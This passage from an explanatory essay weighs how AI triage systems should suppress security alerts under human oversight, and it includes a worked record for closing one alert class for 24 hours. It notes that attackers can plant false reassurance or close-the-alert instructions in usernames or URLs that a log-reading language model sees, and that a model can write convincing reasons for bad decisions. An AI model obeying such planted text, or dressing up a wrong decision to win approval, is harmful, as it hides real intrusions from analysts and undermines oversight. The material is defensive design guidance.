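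Retraining a learned filter may also change its handling of every alert class at once, and engineers can judge the change mostly by its results. Training can make an error permanent, too. If the system wrongly closes an alert, nobody reviews it, and the next version trains on it as an example of a harmless alert, that version learns to repeat the mistake. To prevent this, the team could send a random share of closed alerts to people for review and train only on decisions people have made.

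Unlike failing equipment, an attacker can deliberately exploit alert suppression. They can set off harmless-looking alerts for weeks until the filter treats them as noise, then use the same route for a real break-in. If they know that a suppression ends at 9 a.m., they can finish by 8. If a language model reads the logs, they can also put false reassurance or instructions to close the alert in a username or web address they control. The conditions for restoring alerts should therefore rely on facts that an outsider can't easily fake, and the team shouldn't publish the exact limits.

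AI triage also involves too many decisions for people to approve each one. The filter that Yu and colleagues describe removes about 285,000 alerts a day from one gaming platform. If approving each removal took ten seconds, approval would take almost 800 hours a day, enough work for 99 people on eight-hour shifts. Nobody will pay for that, and the reviewers would soon approve removals without reading them. Individual approval works for shelving because an operator shelves only a few alarms per shift. For triage, people can approve classes, limits and new software versions, but they will have to leave most individual decisions to the software.

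### The case for lighter rules

People who want fewer rules can point out that leaving alerts unfiltered is also dangerous, as the alarm flood at Toledo showed. In an emergency call centre that doesn't rank calls, a caller having a heart attack may wait behind someone reporting a minor collision. *RADAMS* noted that even after researchers had found many ways to reduce alerts, there were still more than people could inspect.

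In the earlier example, analysts who picked 1,000 of the 10,000 daily alerts at random would miss nine of the ten real ones, while the filter would miss one every two days. If approvals delayed the filter by a month, analysts would miss about 255 more real alerts than they would with the filter on, which is more than the filter would miss in a year.

That is a good argument against slow approval, but it depends on the filter performing as well in this centre as it did in its tests. The ranking model in *CT0* did much worse than choosing at random. A team could check the filter's performance by running it beside the analysts for a week or two, letting it mark the alerts it would close but not hide any. Planted attacks would make a short trial far more informative.

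The rules can also depend on what the software does. Software that only reorders a queue may need just a log, planted test alerts and monitoring of unopened alerts. If it closes a whole class of alerts without anyone looking at them, the closure should have an owner, an end time and a written reason. During an emergency, a shift leader could approve a narrow suppression for an hour and complete the record afterwards.

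Documenting a suppressed alert takes less work in AI triage than in a control room, because the software can fill in most of the record. But a language model can also write a convincing reason for a bad decision, and a busy approver may accept it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Requiring approval adds little unless the approver has time to check the evidence and can refuse without falling behind.

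### Closing one class of alerts for 24 hours

In this invented example, a company installs a program on Monday that archives old mail. The program logs in to the mail server every few minutes, and by Tuesday morning a detection rule for rapid logins has raised 390 alerts in 24 hours. The triage system sends a request to close these alerts for a day. Shifts change at 6 a.m., 2 p.m. and 10 p.m. No standard prescribes the record used here for the request, which combines a plant's alarm record and shelving rules with the fields of an Alertmanager silence.

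| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alerts to close | "Rapid logins" on the mail server, only from the archive machine and only for the archive account |
| Start and end | Tuesday 9:25 a.m. to Wednesday 9:25 a.m.; no automatic renewal |
| Expected number | About 400, or 17 an hour |
| Reason | The new archive program reconnects every few minutes |
| Evidence | Approved installation request; the program's own log matches 20 of 20 alerts checked |
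| If the reason is wrong | Somebody is using the archive account to read company mail |
| Response to a real attack | Disable the account, end its sessions, call the incident leader |
| Time to respond | 30 minutes |
| Requested by | Triage system, with the exact versions of its model and instructions |
| Approved and owned by | The morning shift leader, by name and personal login; the next leader accepts it at handover |
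| Never closed under this record | Failed logins, logins from any other machine, anything involving an administrator account |
| Ends early if | More than 40 alerts arrive in an hour; another rule raises an alert about the account or machine; log data stops arriving; anyone changes the triage system |
| Protection without an alert | The account can read only the mailboxes due for archiving, and the server blocks it above a set download limit |
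| Where people can see it | Shift list of active suppressions, with a running count; every closed alert stays searchable |
| Checks | At each handover, an analyst reads 20 closed alerts; the team plants one login from another machine, which must reach an analyst |
| After it ends | Alerts return; a third request in a row needs the security manager's approval |
| Record kept for | 12 months |

An Alertmanager silence has fields for the alerts to match, the start, the end, the creator and a comment. Anything else would have to go in the comment, which colleagues can read but Alertmanager doesn't act on. The conditions for ending a silence early and the list of alerts that must stay visible therefore need code to enforce them.

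The record saves more than six hours for a class of 400 alerts if the shift leader takes 15 minutes to check it and an analyst would otherwise spend one minute on each alert. If every class were that size, the centre's 9,000 daily closures would need about 23 records and less than six hours of checking. Real alerts don't group so evenly, and many classes would have only three or four alerts a day. For those, a record would take more time than reading the alerts, so the system could move these alerts down the queue and leave them open.

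An intruder who took over the archive machine and used the archive account at its usual pace would be the hardest to notice, because the logins would meet every condition in the record. Analysts check 20 of about 133 alerts per shift, so each alert has a 15% chance of being checked, and the analyst might see nothing odd about it. The restrictions on the account would then have to limit the damage.

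If the system makes the same request on Wednesday and Thursday, the team should correct the detection rule so that it recognises the archive program. That change also needs a review and a date for checking whether the program is still in use.
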